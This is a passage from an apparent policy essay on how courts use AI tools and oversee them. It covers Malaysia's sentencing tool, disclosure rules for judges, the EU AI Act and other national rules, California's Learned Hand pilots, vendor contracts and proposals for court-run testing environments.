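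Access to code has also exposed problems in conventional software. New York City's medical examiner claimed secrecy for a DNA program built with public money. When a federal judge ordered the city to release the code to one defendant, experts soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors. Wexler's remedy would help a defendant less against a language model unless the order also let the defense rerun the model and examine its logs.

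### Malaysia's sentencing tool

In February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, used an AI tool to help sentence Denis Modili for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the neighbouring state's government, had built the tool with the judiciary. Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected that the court should consider only the material before it and that the tool might affect the court's thinking, according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020). He also argued that using the tool violated the constitution's guarantees of personal liberty and equality.

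The magistrate went ahead, treating the tool's output as a guideline. *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022) reports that the tool recommended ten months in prison, with a figure of 54.31%. The court read this to Modili and explained the system before accepting his guilty plea a second time. The chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, David Wong, said that this gave defendants a chance to change their plea, according to SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Sentenced 2 Drug Accused Using Artificial Intelligence*.

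That is better notice than most litigants get, because it came before the decision. But Modili probably could not have understood what he heard. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise from the judgment what kind of model the system used and what the percentage might mean.

The magistrate sentenced Modili to 12 months. Chandran (2022), in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, writes that the judge followed the recommendation, but Daud and a later Oxford survey both give the longer sentence of 12 months. Wong had said that nobody would know whether the tool was constitutional until someone tested it in court. Modili did so, but the High Court cut the sentence to six months without giving reasons or deciding whether the tool was constitutional.

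Later courts have not examined the tool either, judging by the cases collected in the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026). In 2021 a Kuala Lumpur magistrate set a fine of 1,800 ringgit after the tool had proposed 800 to 1,000. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan heard an appeal from a man who had received the ten months the tool recommended for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. It upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles.

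The tool recommended ten months both for 0.01 grams and for seven times as much. Other facts it considers, such as age, occupation and criminal record, may justify this. It might equally be giving too little weight to the amount, a legal mistake that would matter to every drug defendant. A court could check by rerunning one of the cases with only the amount changed, but no reported judgment mentions anyone doing so.

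The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, scrutinised the tool outside the courtroom. It learned that the developer had trained the tool on only five years of cases and had removed race as a variable. It also found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed. Ismail told Chandran that "the AI acts like a senior judge", and he worries that young magistrates may accept its answer without question. Defence lawyers in Shanghai can examine even less because, according to Wu and Lin, they lack access to the "206" system.

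### Drafting assistants and parties who are not told

Loomis and Modili at least knew about the tools in their cases. Two large California courts, in Los Angeles and Riverside counties, are testing a drafting assistant called Learned Hand. Both refused to tell CalMatters whether parties know when the tool is tested on their cases. The Los Angeles court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, though its contract also allows tests on pending motions.

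Both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document. A judge would not have to disclose adopting a ten-page AI-generated draft after rewriting one paragraph, or basing a decision on an AI research memo. State rules add only a duty to consider disclosure, as the Los Angeles court's chief executive, David Slayton, acknowledged in Infobae's *Jueces de Los Ángeles implementan inteligencia artificial para agilizar fallos* (2026).

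Litigants could try to spot AI writing using the advice in the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*. But Learned Hand can work from samples of a judge's own writing, the Los Angeles Times reported, so a draft in the judge's usual style would show few signs that AI wrote it.

Many judges expect more openness from lawyers. A growing number have issued orders on the use of generative AI in filings, according to the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reported in October that judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, now require a disclaimer on AI-assisted filings. New York's court rules, however, have let lawyers use AI without disclosing it since June 2026, according to McKinstry, Howington and Strickland's *4 Tips For Using AI To Max Fee Awards* (2026).

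### Whether judges should have to disclose

The simplest argument for compulsory disclosure is that people need to know a judge used a tool before they can challenge it or benefit from any other form of access. Another argument is equal treatment, which led Judge Smith in Illinois to publish her statement. She said in the National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift* that openness would remove some of the suspicion around AI in the courts.

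Opponents of compulsory disclosure can point out that judges have never had to disclose a clerk's memo. Confidentiality lets a judge try out a bad idea in chambers and drop it. A party who dislikes a ruling can attack its reasons whoever wrote them, and in California the parties can often read a tentative ruling and argue against it before it becomes final. Compulsory disclosure might also give every losing party a new ground of appeal, so that courts spend their time on disputes about software. Since ordinary research products now contain AI, a judge following a broad disclosure rule would attach the same notice to every order, and lawyers would soon stop reading it.

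The comparison with clerks is weaker for summaries of the evidence than for drafts. *Gardner* concerned information that the defendant had no chance to "deny or explain". If an AI summary reports that a tenant received a warning letter that does not exist, the judge has taken in new, false information that the tenant cannot answer. The supposed letter may make the judge doubt the rest of the tenant's story without ever being mentioned in the ruling. A clerk can make the same mistake, but when a shared tool makes it, lawyers who are never told about the tool cannot compare their cases for similar errors.

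The objection about useless notices is sound against a broad disclosure rule, but a narrower rule could avoid the problem. It could require a judge to tell the parties when a tool summarised the evidence or proposed an outcome before she had decided, and exempt spelling checks and case searches. She could give both sides the summary before the hearing, in time for them to correct it, and keep her own notes and her clerk's memos private. The court would also keep the output and record which version of the tool produced it, so that someone could rerun the tool on appeal.

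Such a rule would take up some of judges' time and lead to some pointless appeals. It would also depend on judges being honest and knowing what their staff had done. Judge Neals did not know that an intern in his chambers had used ChatGPT. Even so, the rule would give a civil litigant in Los Angeles notice of the tool and a copy of the output the judge received, which is roughly what Loomis had when he lost.

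## What the rules on human oversight require

Telling the parties about a tool does not ensure that a judge checks its output. Rule-makers in several countries now require some form of check. They agree that a judge must make the final decision, but they are much vaguer about what she must do before approving an output. The most detailed rules, in the European Union's AI Act, will not bind courts or their suppliers on this point until December 2027.

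The rules differ on who must review the output, how competent that person must be, whether they can reject it, what must be recorded, and what the developer must do.

### Which court tools the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 8(a) of the annex covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. According to Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties.

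The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply point 8(a) to particular tools. Even the final version will not be binding, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under the draft, a drafting assistant that reads the submissions, finds the relevant law and writes a ruling is high-risk, even if it handles only small claims. A tool that recommends similar cases is high-risk if it chooses precedents by analysing the facts of the case, but not if it only searches by keyword or area of law. Risk scores for defendants fall under a separate entry on predicting whether a particular person will offend. An outcome predictor that a lawyer uses to advise a client is outside point 8(a), because the lawyer is not acting for the court.

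The classification depends on the purpose the developer states, so a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the list even when a judge uses it to draft a ruling. Article 25 partly closes this gap by giving the developer's responsibilities to any organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose. A court that officially adopted an ordinary chatbot for drafting could take on those responsibilities. It is less clear who would be responsible if an intern used one in secret, as happened in Judge Neals's chambers in New Jersey.

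### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A developer can exempt a tool on the list if it does not materially influence decisions and meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The tool must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the style of a judgment;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
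- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing a file.

Tools that profile people cannot use the exemption, so risk scores do not qualify. Developers decide for themselves whether a tool qualifies, but they must document their reasoning and register the tool.

A vendor cannot qualify for the exemption just by promising that a judge will check the output. The European Commission says that human involvement does not change what a system is for. A tool that recommends how to decide a case is therefore high-risk even if the judge reviews the recommendation carefully.

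The third condition could exempt some deviation alerts, but only if the judge has already finished her assessment and the alert explains the discrepancy without proposing a new answer. She must then carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that covers everything she considered the first time. This requirement describes a more demanding review than the Act's duties for high-risk systems do, even though it applies to tools exempt from those duties. An alert that also rated judges on how often they deviated would probably lose the exemption, since the Commission treats a similar evaluation of recruiters as profiling.

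The Commission's treatment of chronologies is harder to defend. It places a tool that builds a timeline from the evidence outside point 8(a) because, in its view, the tool organises the material without evaluating it. But a program that builds a timeline from 2,000 pages has to select events, and it may leave out one that matters. The Commission recognises this danger in summaries, and says that software selecting the key arguments from a hearing transcript may be high-risk.

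Exempting language editing is safer, but it still carries some risk. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*, an opinion piece on Indian courts, cites studies in which language models lost some of a text's meaning while improving its style. Even a one-word edit to a court order, such as changing "may" to "must", can turn a permission into an obligation.

### What the developer and the court must each do

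The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a public authority can be a provider, so a court that builds and uses its own tool has the duties of both.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and ignore, override or reverse its output in any particular case. The provider must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, but awareness is a weak remedy. A notice about this bias on every draft might satisfy the duty without changing how anyone reads the draft.

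Other articles require the provider to build in automatic logging and to document its main design choices and the reasons for them. The developer of a risk score would have to explain in writing why it used rearrest as the label, an explanation that Eaglin could not find for COMPAS. But this documentation goes to regulators, so a judge or defendant may never see it. An outside body will not normally examine it before the tool reaches a court, either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that, of the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve outside assessors.

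Under Article 26, a court that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define "support", but the term could reasonably include enough time to read the file. The court must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

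Under the two articles, the provider must make it possible to reject an output and the court must appoint someone able to do so, but neither article expressly requires that person to check every draft.

### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

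The duties apply later to systems that developers put into service before December 2027, as long as their design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, the final deadline is 2 August 2030. A court could therefore start using a drafting assistant in November 2027, and neither it nor the vendor would have to comply for almost three years. People will probably disagree about whether replacing the base model counts as a significant design change.

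The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

### England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's position statement, published on 9 October 2026, already applies and places stricter requirements on the individual judge. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and AI must not determine the outcome of a case. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* also reports that AI must not replace the judge's assessment of the evidence.

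"Verify" is the most useful word in this rule, because a judge can review a draft just by reading it but has to compare it with something else to verify it. To verify a summary of the evidence, she has to check it against at least some of that evidence. The rule does not specify how much, and checking every line against the file would use up most of the time the summary saved. Pilot projects have tested how much human checking different outputs need, and their results could give judges a more precise standard.

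The statement affects developers because the courts control which tools judges may use. A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, assesses legal, ethical, operational and security issues before a new product or use can go ahead. According to Legal Cheek, the group will be "the sole route for oversight" of how the courts develop, test and deploy AI tools, and people can take concerns to it. Approved tools must store data in the UK and have web access turned off.

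A single group can withdraw a faulty tool from every court at once, and it can see complaints from judges who would never otherwise discuss them with each other. But if it misses a fault, no other body is responsible for finding it. An appeal court might notice the resulting error in one case without knowing that a tool caused it.

The separate guidance for judges, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary updated in October 2025, also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. It does not generally require judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

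### China, Brazil, the Philippines and India

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that prohibits AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes, and makes the judge responsible for the decision. Judges may decline a tool's help or stop using it at any time. But the opinion also encourages courts to use deviation alerts and allows court officials to refer to AI results when they supervise judges. A judge who is free to ignore an alert may still follow it if she expects a superior to ask why she didn't.

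Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted its current rules, Resolution 615, in March 2025. They ban tools whose results a person cannot revise, and tools that predict reoffending to help justify a ruling. Help with drafting counts as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions on the merits, supervises the drafting and settles the final text. A tool that itself draws conclusions about how the law applies to the facts is high-risk. When a judge uses generative AI to help write a ruling, the court's internal system must record this automatically, but the judge can choose whether to mention it in the ruling. That choice may help explain why so few Brazilian judges systematically disclose that they use it.

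The Philippine Supreme Court approved a framework for AI use in the judiciary on 18 February 2026. It also covers outside contractors who build tools for the courts. Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026) reports that nobody may use a tool without the full court's approval, and that training must cover bias and automation errors. Daily Tribune's *May AI decide a court case?* (2026) reports that AI output may not be the "sole, primary or determinative basis" of a ruling. The decision-maker must do the legal reasoning and reach the final conclusions independently. Anyone who uses a tool must preserve its output and disclose what they used it for and how much human control was involved.

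Deccan Herald reports that the 2026 policy of the Gujarat High Court in India prohibits AI for drafting orders and for sentencing, but permits it for administration, research and support in drafting. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to review carefully, provided everyone knows which tasks it covers. That can be unclear, because a research memo that sets out the facts, the law and the stronger argument is close to an order without the ruling.

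UNESCO published non-binding guidelines for courts in December 2025, with 15 principles covering the whole life of an AI tool. In UNESCO's 2024 survey, 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, but only 9% had received any training or information about it, according to HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases*. Rules that depend on a competent reviewer will achieve little where training is still this rare.

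| Question | EU AI Act, high-risk tools | England and Wales | Brazil | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | People the court assigns | The responsible judge | The judge | The user, with conclusions left to the decision-maker |
| With what competence? | Necessary competence and training | Training from the Judicial College | Training for users | Training on bias and automation errors |
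| With what power to reject? | To ignore, override or reverse any output | No use of an output without the judge's approval | To revise any result | Output cannot determine the ruling |
| What record? | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Automatic internal record of generative drafting | Saved output and a disclosure |
| What from the developer? | Design for oversight, logs and documentation | Steering group's assessment before use | Tools that allow human revision | Compliance with the framework and the full court's approval |

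### The stalled American rules

The US federal courts have been working on AI rules too, but Overley (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were close to shelving the project. They were struggling with the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the definition of AI.

The main proposal, Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, concerned evidence that parties bring to court. If a party offered a machine's output without an expert witness to explain it, the judge would have applied the same reliability test as for expert testimony. For example, a company could not have avoided questions about its accident-reconstruction software by not calling an expert. But the rule would not have governed a judge's own drafting assistant, so its failure changes little about the oversight of judges' tools.

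Five judges, including Rodriguez and Schlegel, and the researcher Maura Grossman wrote voluntary guidelines for American judges in 2025. According to sud.ua's *В США опубликовали рекомендации по использованию ИИ государственными и федеральными судами*, the guidelines call for human verification of all AI output and particular caution with tools used for decisions such as pretrial release. They warn of automation bias and of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept an output because it matches what one already believes. For example, a judge who expects tenants to be at fault may check a draft less carefully if it rules against the tenant.

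### Forty drafts in a day

A hypothetical small-claims judge opens a queue of forty draft rulings. Each is well written and cites real cases. After eight hours of work, she has approved them all unchanged.

| Rule | Do the forty approvals satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Probably, if the vendor and the court have met their own duties |
| England and Wales | Only if she verified each draft and did her own reasoning |
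| China's 2022 opinion | Formally yes, because she made the decisions and is responsible for them |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Only if she properly reviewed each draft; low-risk treatment also requires her instructions on the merits |
| Philippine framework | Only if she reached each conclusion independently and made the disclosures |
| Gujarat High Court policy | No, because AI may not draft orders |

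She had 12 minutes for each case, which may be enough for some. If a supplier claims an unpaid invoice and the customer has not replied, she can check the invoice, the contract and the proof that the customer received the claim. If a landlord and tenant have filed 80 pages of letters and photographs about a leaking roof, 12 minutes allows nine seconds a page, with no time left to read the draft. She can confirm that the draft makes sense, but not that it describes the dispute correctly. Her approval could be real oversight in the invoice case but not in the roof case, though the court might record the same click for both.

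The absence of corrections also doesn't prove that she was careless. If one draft in 50 is wrong, the chance that all forty are right is 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 45%, so even a perfect reviewer would often finish the day without changing anything. But over 20 such days, she would see 800 drafts, about 16 of them wrong. If she had still corrected none, she would almost certainly have missed some errors.

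To use this test, a court would need to know the tool's error rate. It could estimate this by having another judge decide a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts. It could also plant a few drafts with known errors in the queue, count how many the judge caught, and remove the rest before they took effect. Judges might fairly object that administrators could use the results to pressure them. The court could reduce that risk by giving each judge her own results privately and publishing only the overall rate.

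The Brazilian and Philippine rules would create some of the evidence for such a check, since they require a record that a judge used AI. The English rule sets a higher standard for each decision, but a court that collects only signatures cannot tell whether judges meet it. A limit on the number of drafts per day would be easier to enforce, but it would allow more time than judges need for undisputed invoices and too little for a difficult tenancy case.

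### Whether developers must employ lawyers

The AI Act does not require a provider to have a lawyer or judge on its development team. It encourages voluntary codes of conduct that promote diverse teams, but a team can be diverse in this sense without including anyone with legal training. The closest European statement to such a requirement is in a non-binding 2018 ethical charter from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body. The charter says that people who design machine-learning models for courts should be able to draw on the expertise of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers.

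In England and Wales, legal knowledge comes in later, when the steering group assesses a finished product or a proposed use. That assessment can reveal that a tool applies the wrong statute, but it is less likely to reveal a badly chosen label or a gap in the source library unless someone asks the developer how it chose its labels and sources.

Some public bodies involve lawyers without a rule requiring it. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* reports that the UK Ministry of Justice plans to work with "top legal experts" as well as AI developers to build AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The article describes the ministry's AI unit as a mix of experts in AI, ethics, policy, design, operations and change management. Law is not on the list, though the unit could consult the ministry's many lawyers.

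Requiring legal approval of specific choices, such as the label, the threshold and the contents of the source library, would be more useful than requiring every team to include a lawyer. Someone with authority over those questions would have to approve each choice before a court uses the tool. Requiring only a lawyer on the team would be easy to satisfy but might change little, because developers could ask the lawyer just to rate the system's explanations, as with the Indian system *Vichara*.

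## Whether courts can take charge of the tools themselves

A court can approve a tool's label, threshold or source library only if it knows these are choices and has some power over them. It gets most of that power before judges use the software, when it writes the contract, tests the product or decides to build its own. Two California courts are at this stage with Learned Hand, the drafting assistant described earlier, and have said little about how they will evaluate it.

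### The Learned Hand pilots

Documents obtained for CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) describe both pilots. The Los Angeles County court has a contract worth roughly $314,000. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. Riverside County pays $10,000 and has given access to seven attorneys, who use it to write research memos but not tentative rulings.

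The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. It allows the court to use the tool on motions to suppress, which decide what evidence prosecutors may present at trial, and on requests for relief after a conviction. In March 2026, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was racially biased. One judge who was present understood that the tool could write tentative decisions on whether a petition should go further. The court's chief executive and Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, denied any such plan. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said nothing had begun.

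Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, had only recently learned that the tool might be used outside civil cases. She explained that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. This is reasonable to a degree, since a supplier may later appear before them as a party. But it also means that the people who best understand motions to suppress have no say in whether the contract should cover them.

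Workload guided the choice of tasks in Riverside. Klapper suggested starting with one common civil motion and asked for a list of those "that generate the most pain". An administrator named disputes over attorney fees and over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. This is a reasonable way to find where help would save the most time, but judges have more trouble noticing what a summary has left out when the file is larger.

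### A vendor with lawyers and a base model without them

Learned Hand's developers have some legal expertise. Before founding the company, Klapper clerked for a federal appeals judge, litigated commercial disputes and worked at the technology company Palantir, according to Stanford Law School's biography *Shlomo Klapper*. Clio, which mainly sells software to law firms, has since bought Learned Hand, according to Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand*. Clio had already hired Pablo Arredondo, a former patent litigator who helped develop the research product CoCounsel, to lead its work for courts, LawNext's *Pablo Arredondo, Casetext Cofounder and Legal AI Pioneer, Joins Clio* (2026) reports. It then recruited Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, according to Legal Futures' *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026).

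Their experience can improve everything the company builds itself, such as the standing instructions, the source library and the checks on each draft. Klapper told the Los Angeles Times that a process called "Deep Verify" compares every sentence of a draft order with its sources. This should catch an invented precedent, but it is less likely to catch a missing argument, because an omission leaves no sentence to check.

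The text comes from a combination of models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Learned Hand can choose among them and instruct them but, like other companies that adapt a base model, would not normally control their training. Choices made in training can affect what a model later writes. As a small example, Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin of Stanford explain that ChatGPT overused the word "delve" because much of the data from its later training came from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common (Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*).

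A language model's habits of usage, such as overusing "delve", do no harm in a research memo, but they could affect the result if judges use models to help find the ordinary meaning of legal texts, as federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom has suggested. Suppose a lease bans "vehicles" from a courtyard and a tenant leaves an electric scooter there. A model might call the scooter a vehicle because of how people write in another country, and neither the judge nor the vendor's lawyers would know. Ho and Martin warn that treating a model as a neutral measure of meaning could give its developer unnoticed influence over interpretation. They also cite research in which small changes to the question changed the model's answer.

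### What a contract can settle

In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that a government makes policy whenever it buys a machine-learning system, because the design settles which goals matter and which errors are acceptable. Officials tend to treat the purchase as routine and leave those questions to the vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to decide these questions as they decide other policies, with expert advice, public participation and recorded reasons. They also favour "contestable" designs, which expose the settings that involve value judgments so that people can question and change them.

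They wrote about administrative agencies, but the Los Angeles contract fits their description well. It lists summarising a defendant's challenge to the evidence as a possible use, although whether a machine should do this is a question of criminal procedure. Under their approach, the court would have published the list, heard from prosecutors and public defenders, and given reasons. That would take months, and a court with a serious backlog might fairly object to spending that long on a tool it may never adopt.

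Other terms concern what the vendor may do after the sale. Ho and Martin want contracts that forbid the vendor from training on the court's data or keeping copies, restrict its employees' access to judges' questions, and ban profiling of users. Without such terms, an AI company with a case before a judge might be able to study her questions and adjust its arguments. They also want to stop vendors from giving judges a special version of a product. Their example is Uber, which identified police regulators and showed them an app full of cars that did not exist.

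The contract term that most affects control is a duty to tell the court about significant changes to the model. With notice alone, the court only learns that its tool has changed. To regain control over when to update, it would also need the right to keep the old version until it had tested the new one. Judges would then sometimes work with an outdated model, and the vendor would have to maintain two versions and would probably charge for it. A single county court has little bargaining power to get these terms. Ho and Martin recommend that the judiciary buy as a group, though they admit that even then its order may be smaller than a mid-sized company's.

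A court that signs a contract with a start-up might not consider who could later buy the company. Clio bought Learned Hand while the Los Angeles court was still testing its product in a pilot that runs into early 2027. Clio says that more than 400,000 legal professionals use its platform, and some of them presumably appear before judges who use Learned Hand. There is no sign that Clio passes information between lawyers and judges. A less obvious risk is that both may come to rely on the same search technology. If it misses a relevant precedent, the lawyers on both sides and the judge could all miss it, whereas a judge with separate tools might find it. A contract could require the vendor to keep the court's data separate and let the court leave if the vendor is sold, but leaving means retraining staff and starting the evaluation again.

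### Testing the product before judges use it

The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter. It told CalMatters that it applies the standards it expects of law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. The court would not describe in detail what would justify extending the tool to criminal or family cases. Riverside's chief executive, Jason Galkin, said that his court had no set criteria for expansion because it was still finding out whether the tool helped staff at all.

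Klapper sees testing as the machine's advantage over people. He says of his tool that "we can test it and people have tested it", though he does not claim that it is free of bias. Volokh made a similar argument about testing for prejudice. But the company had published no test results by May 2026, and neither it nor the two courts appear to have published any since, so defence lawyers in Los Angeles cannot use this advantage.

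Michigan's Supreme Court ran a more specific test during its pilot. Users compared the tool's work with the court's own work in past cases, according to National Law Review's *The Michigan Supreme Court Contracts with Learned Hand for Purpose-Built Judicial AI*. This comparison applies the court's standards instead of the vendor's, but like a test on past rulings, it rewards a tool for repeating the court's mistakes.

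Suppose a court keeps 200 closed motions for such a test, and an attorney needs half an hour to check each draft. At $100 an hour, the 100 hours of checking would cost $10,000, as much as Riverside's whole contract. The court should also repeat the test whenever the base model changes. Even if the attorney finds no serious errors, the court cannot rule out an error rate of about 1.5%, or 150 drafts with serious errors in every 10,000 motions.

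Researchers tested an assistant on a much larger scale in Pakistan and published the results. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that they randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and six 90-minute lectures on what it did well and how to check its output. The second received the tool and a general seminar on law and technology, and the third received only the seminar.

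Access to the tool without the targeted lectures did little. Courts resolved more cases where more judges had attended the lectures, with an increase of about 6.3% per year in districts with a moderate share of trained judges. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly. A language model, whose ratings two Pakistani lawyers validated, rated the trained judges' rulings as better in 59% of paired comparisons, compared with 42% for the control group. These results give a court manager fairly good evidence about speed and quality. They do not show whether the same judges would have reached different outcomes with another base model, because every judge who had the tool had the same one.

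### A testing environment that the judiciary runs

Ho and Martin propose a "playground", a secure website where judges and court staff could put the same question to models from several companies and compare the results directly. The judiciary would run the site, control access and keep the records, while the models stayed on the companies' computers. At first, users could enter only public documents. Users could see each model's sources and intermediate steps. The site would also record which version of the model produced each answer, since an update might make the answer impossible to reproduce a month later.

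The intermediate steps matter because a polished memo can hide how little a model has read. In one of their demonstrations, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had to assess how a US agency had answered objections to scrapping its environmental rules. The public had submitted 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the model read more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memo with quotations and precise citations. Its search log showed that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, so it could easily have missed an objection raised by only one organisation. A judge who saw only the memo would have had no reason to suspect this.

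Comparing products could also help courts choose which to buy. When Ho and Martin asked about open-meetings laws in ten states, a Westlaw tool analysed the wrong law for Pennsylvania, one on municipal pensions, and gave no answer for Tennessee. Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes but did substantially better on at least seven states. In an earlier test, the Westlaw tool had found fewer than half as many federal crimes as a Google model and had invented 121 provisions. Ho directs a Stanford laboratory that builds a competing research system, so a court would do well to repeat these comparisons itself, as the proposal would allow.

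Stanford already runs a playground for its nearly 40,000 students and staff. It needs one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, or at most a couple of dollars per person, though the cost would probably be higher for judges who upload long case files. Since January 2025, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports American state courts, has offered judges and court staff something similar on a private site. The site comes from a consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute, according to NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025). Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools to courts, so this arrangement is not quite as vendor-neutral as the one Ho and Martin have in mind.

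A playground would let the court take back the choice of base model, or at least question a vendor's choice. It would reveal less about a finished product such as Learned Hand, because the product's instructions and library can change what the same model writes. A body like England's steering group could require vendors to submit their products to the same tests.

### Involving judges from the start

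Testing a finished product comes too late to influence some decisions, because the developer has already chosen the product's task, its sources and what appears on the screen. Jumpei Komoda, an assistant judge in Japan, wants courts involved in a tool's design, development, deployment and monitoring (Komoda 2023, *Designing AI for Courts*). He would open the discussion of design to every judge and clerk who handles cases, instead of leaving it to a few executives and experts. He warns that relying too much on commercial products will make courts less accountable and less responsive.

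For an eviction tool, judges might decide in the design phase that it should set out both sides' arguments without choosing the decisive issue. During development, they could ask that the source library include trial orders as well as appeal rulings. Later, they would decide which staff may use the tool, and they would report the errors they find. Otherwise, the vendor would make these choices.

How a tool displays its output is another such choice, and a court could easily overlook it. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the interface affects how judges use what a model writes. A summary might, for instance, list the documents it does not cite. A judge could then open those documents, which is quicker than reading the whole file.

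Lawyers helped to build the Solution Explorer in British Columbia, which gives people legal information before they file a claim with the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Komoda reports that people used it 37,903 times in a year and only 14% of those sessions led to a claim. Some of the other users may have settled their disputes, but some may have given up.

The main drawback is that this would take up judges' time, which courts buy these tools to save. Judges may also disagree about what they want, or ask for whatever makes their own work easiest. Vendors consult users too, but the company then decides which requests to follow. Arredondo told LawNext that appeals judges, trial judges and magistrates need different things, and that he would begin by talking to them. The ethical limits Jessner mentioned need not prevent judges from taking a stronger role, since judges could write the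 requirements before the court approaches any company.

### Building a system in house

A court that builds its own system can also choose the labels, the instructions and the date of each update. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing a language model for sentencing and training it on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazilian courts are building their own generative tools, with strong central leadership and a shared commitment to digital records. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, helped draft the country's rules on generative AI in courts.

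| Arrangement | Who writes the instructions and chooses the sources | Who trains the base model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Hand in Los Angeles | The vendor | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | About $314,000 for the pilot |
| A playground like Stanford's | The institution and its users | Several AI companies | Tens of thousands of dollars a month, plus staff |
| South Korea's sentencing model | The court | The court, at least in part | More than $7 million |

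Ho and Martin doubt that American courts could follow South Korea, because the courts are short of technical staff and still struggle with document management. A court that wants to run a model on its own computers is also limited to models that developers have released for others to run, which have tended to be weaker than the best commercial ones. A court could build only the outer layer and rent the base model, which would be cheaper, but it would have no more say over the model's training than Learned Hand has.

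Owning a tool also does not improve the design choices behind it. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice developed Socrates, a research tool that finds similar cases and suggests a decision. Komoda says the court first trained it on more than 300,000 rulings. A tool trained on past rulings can repeat the mistakes in them, whether a court or a company built it.

### Dividing the work between judge and AI

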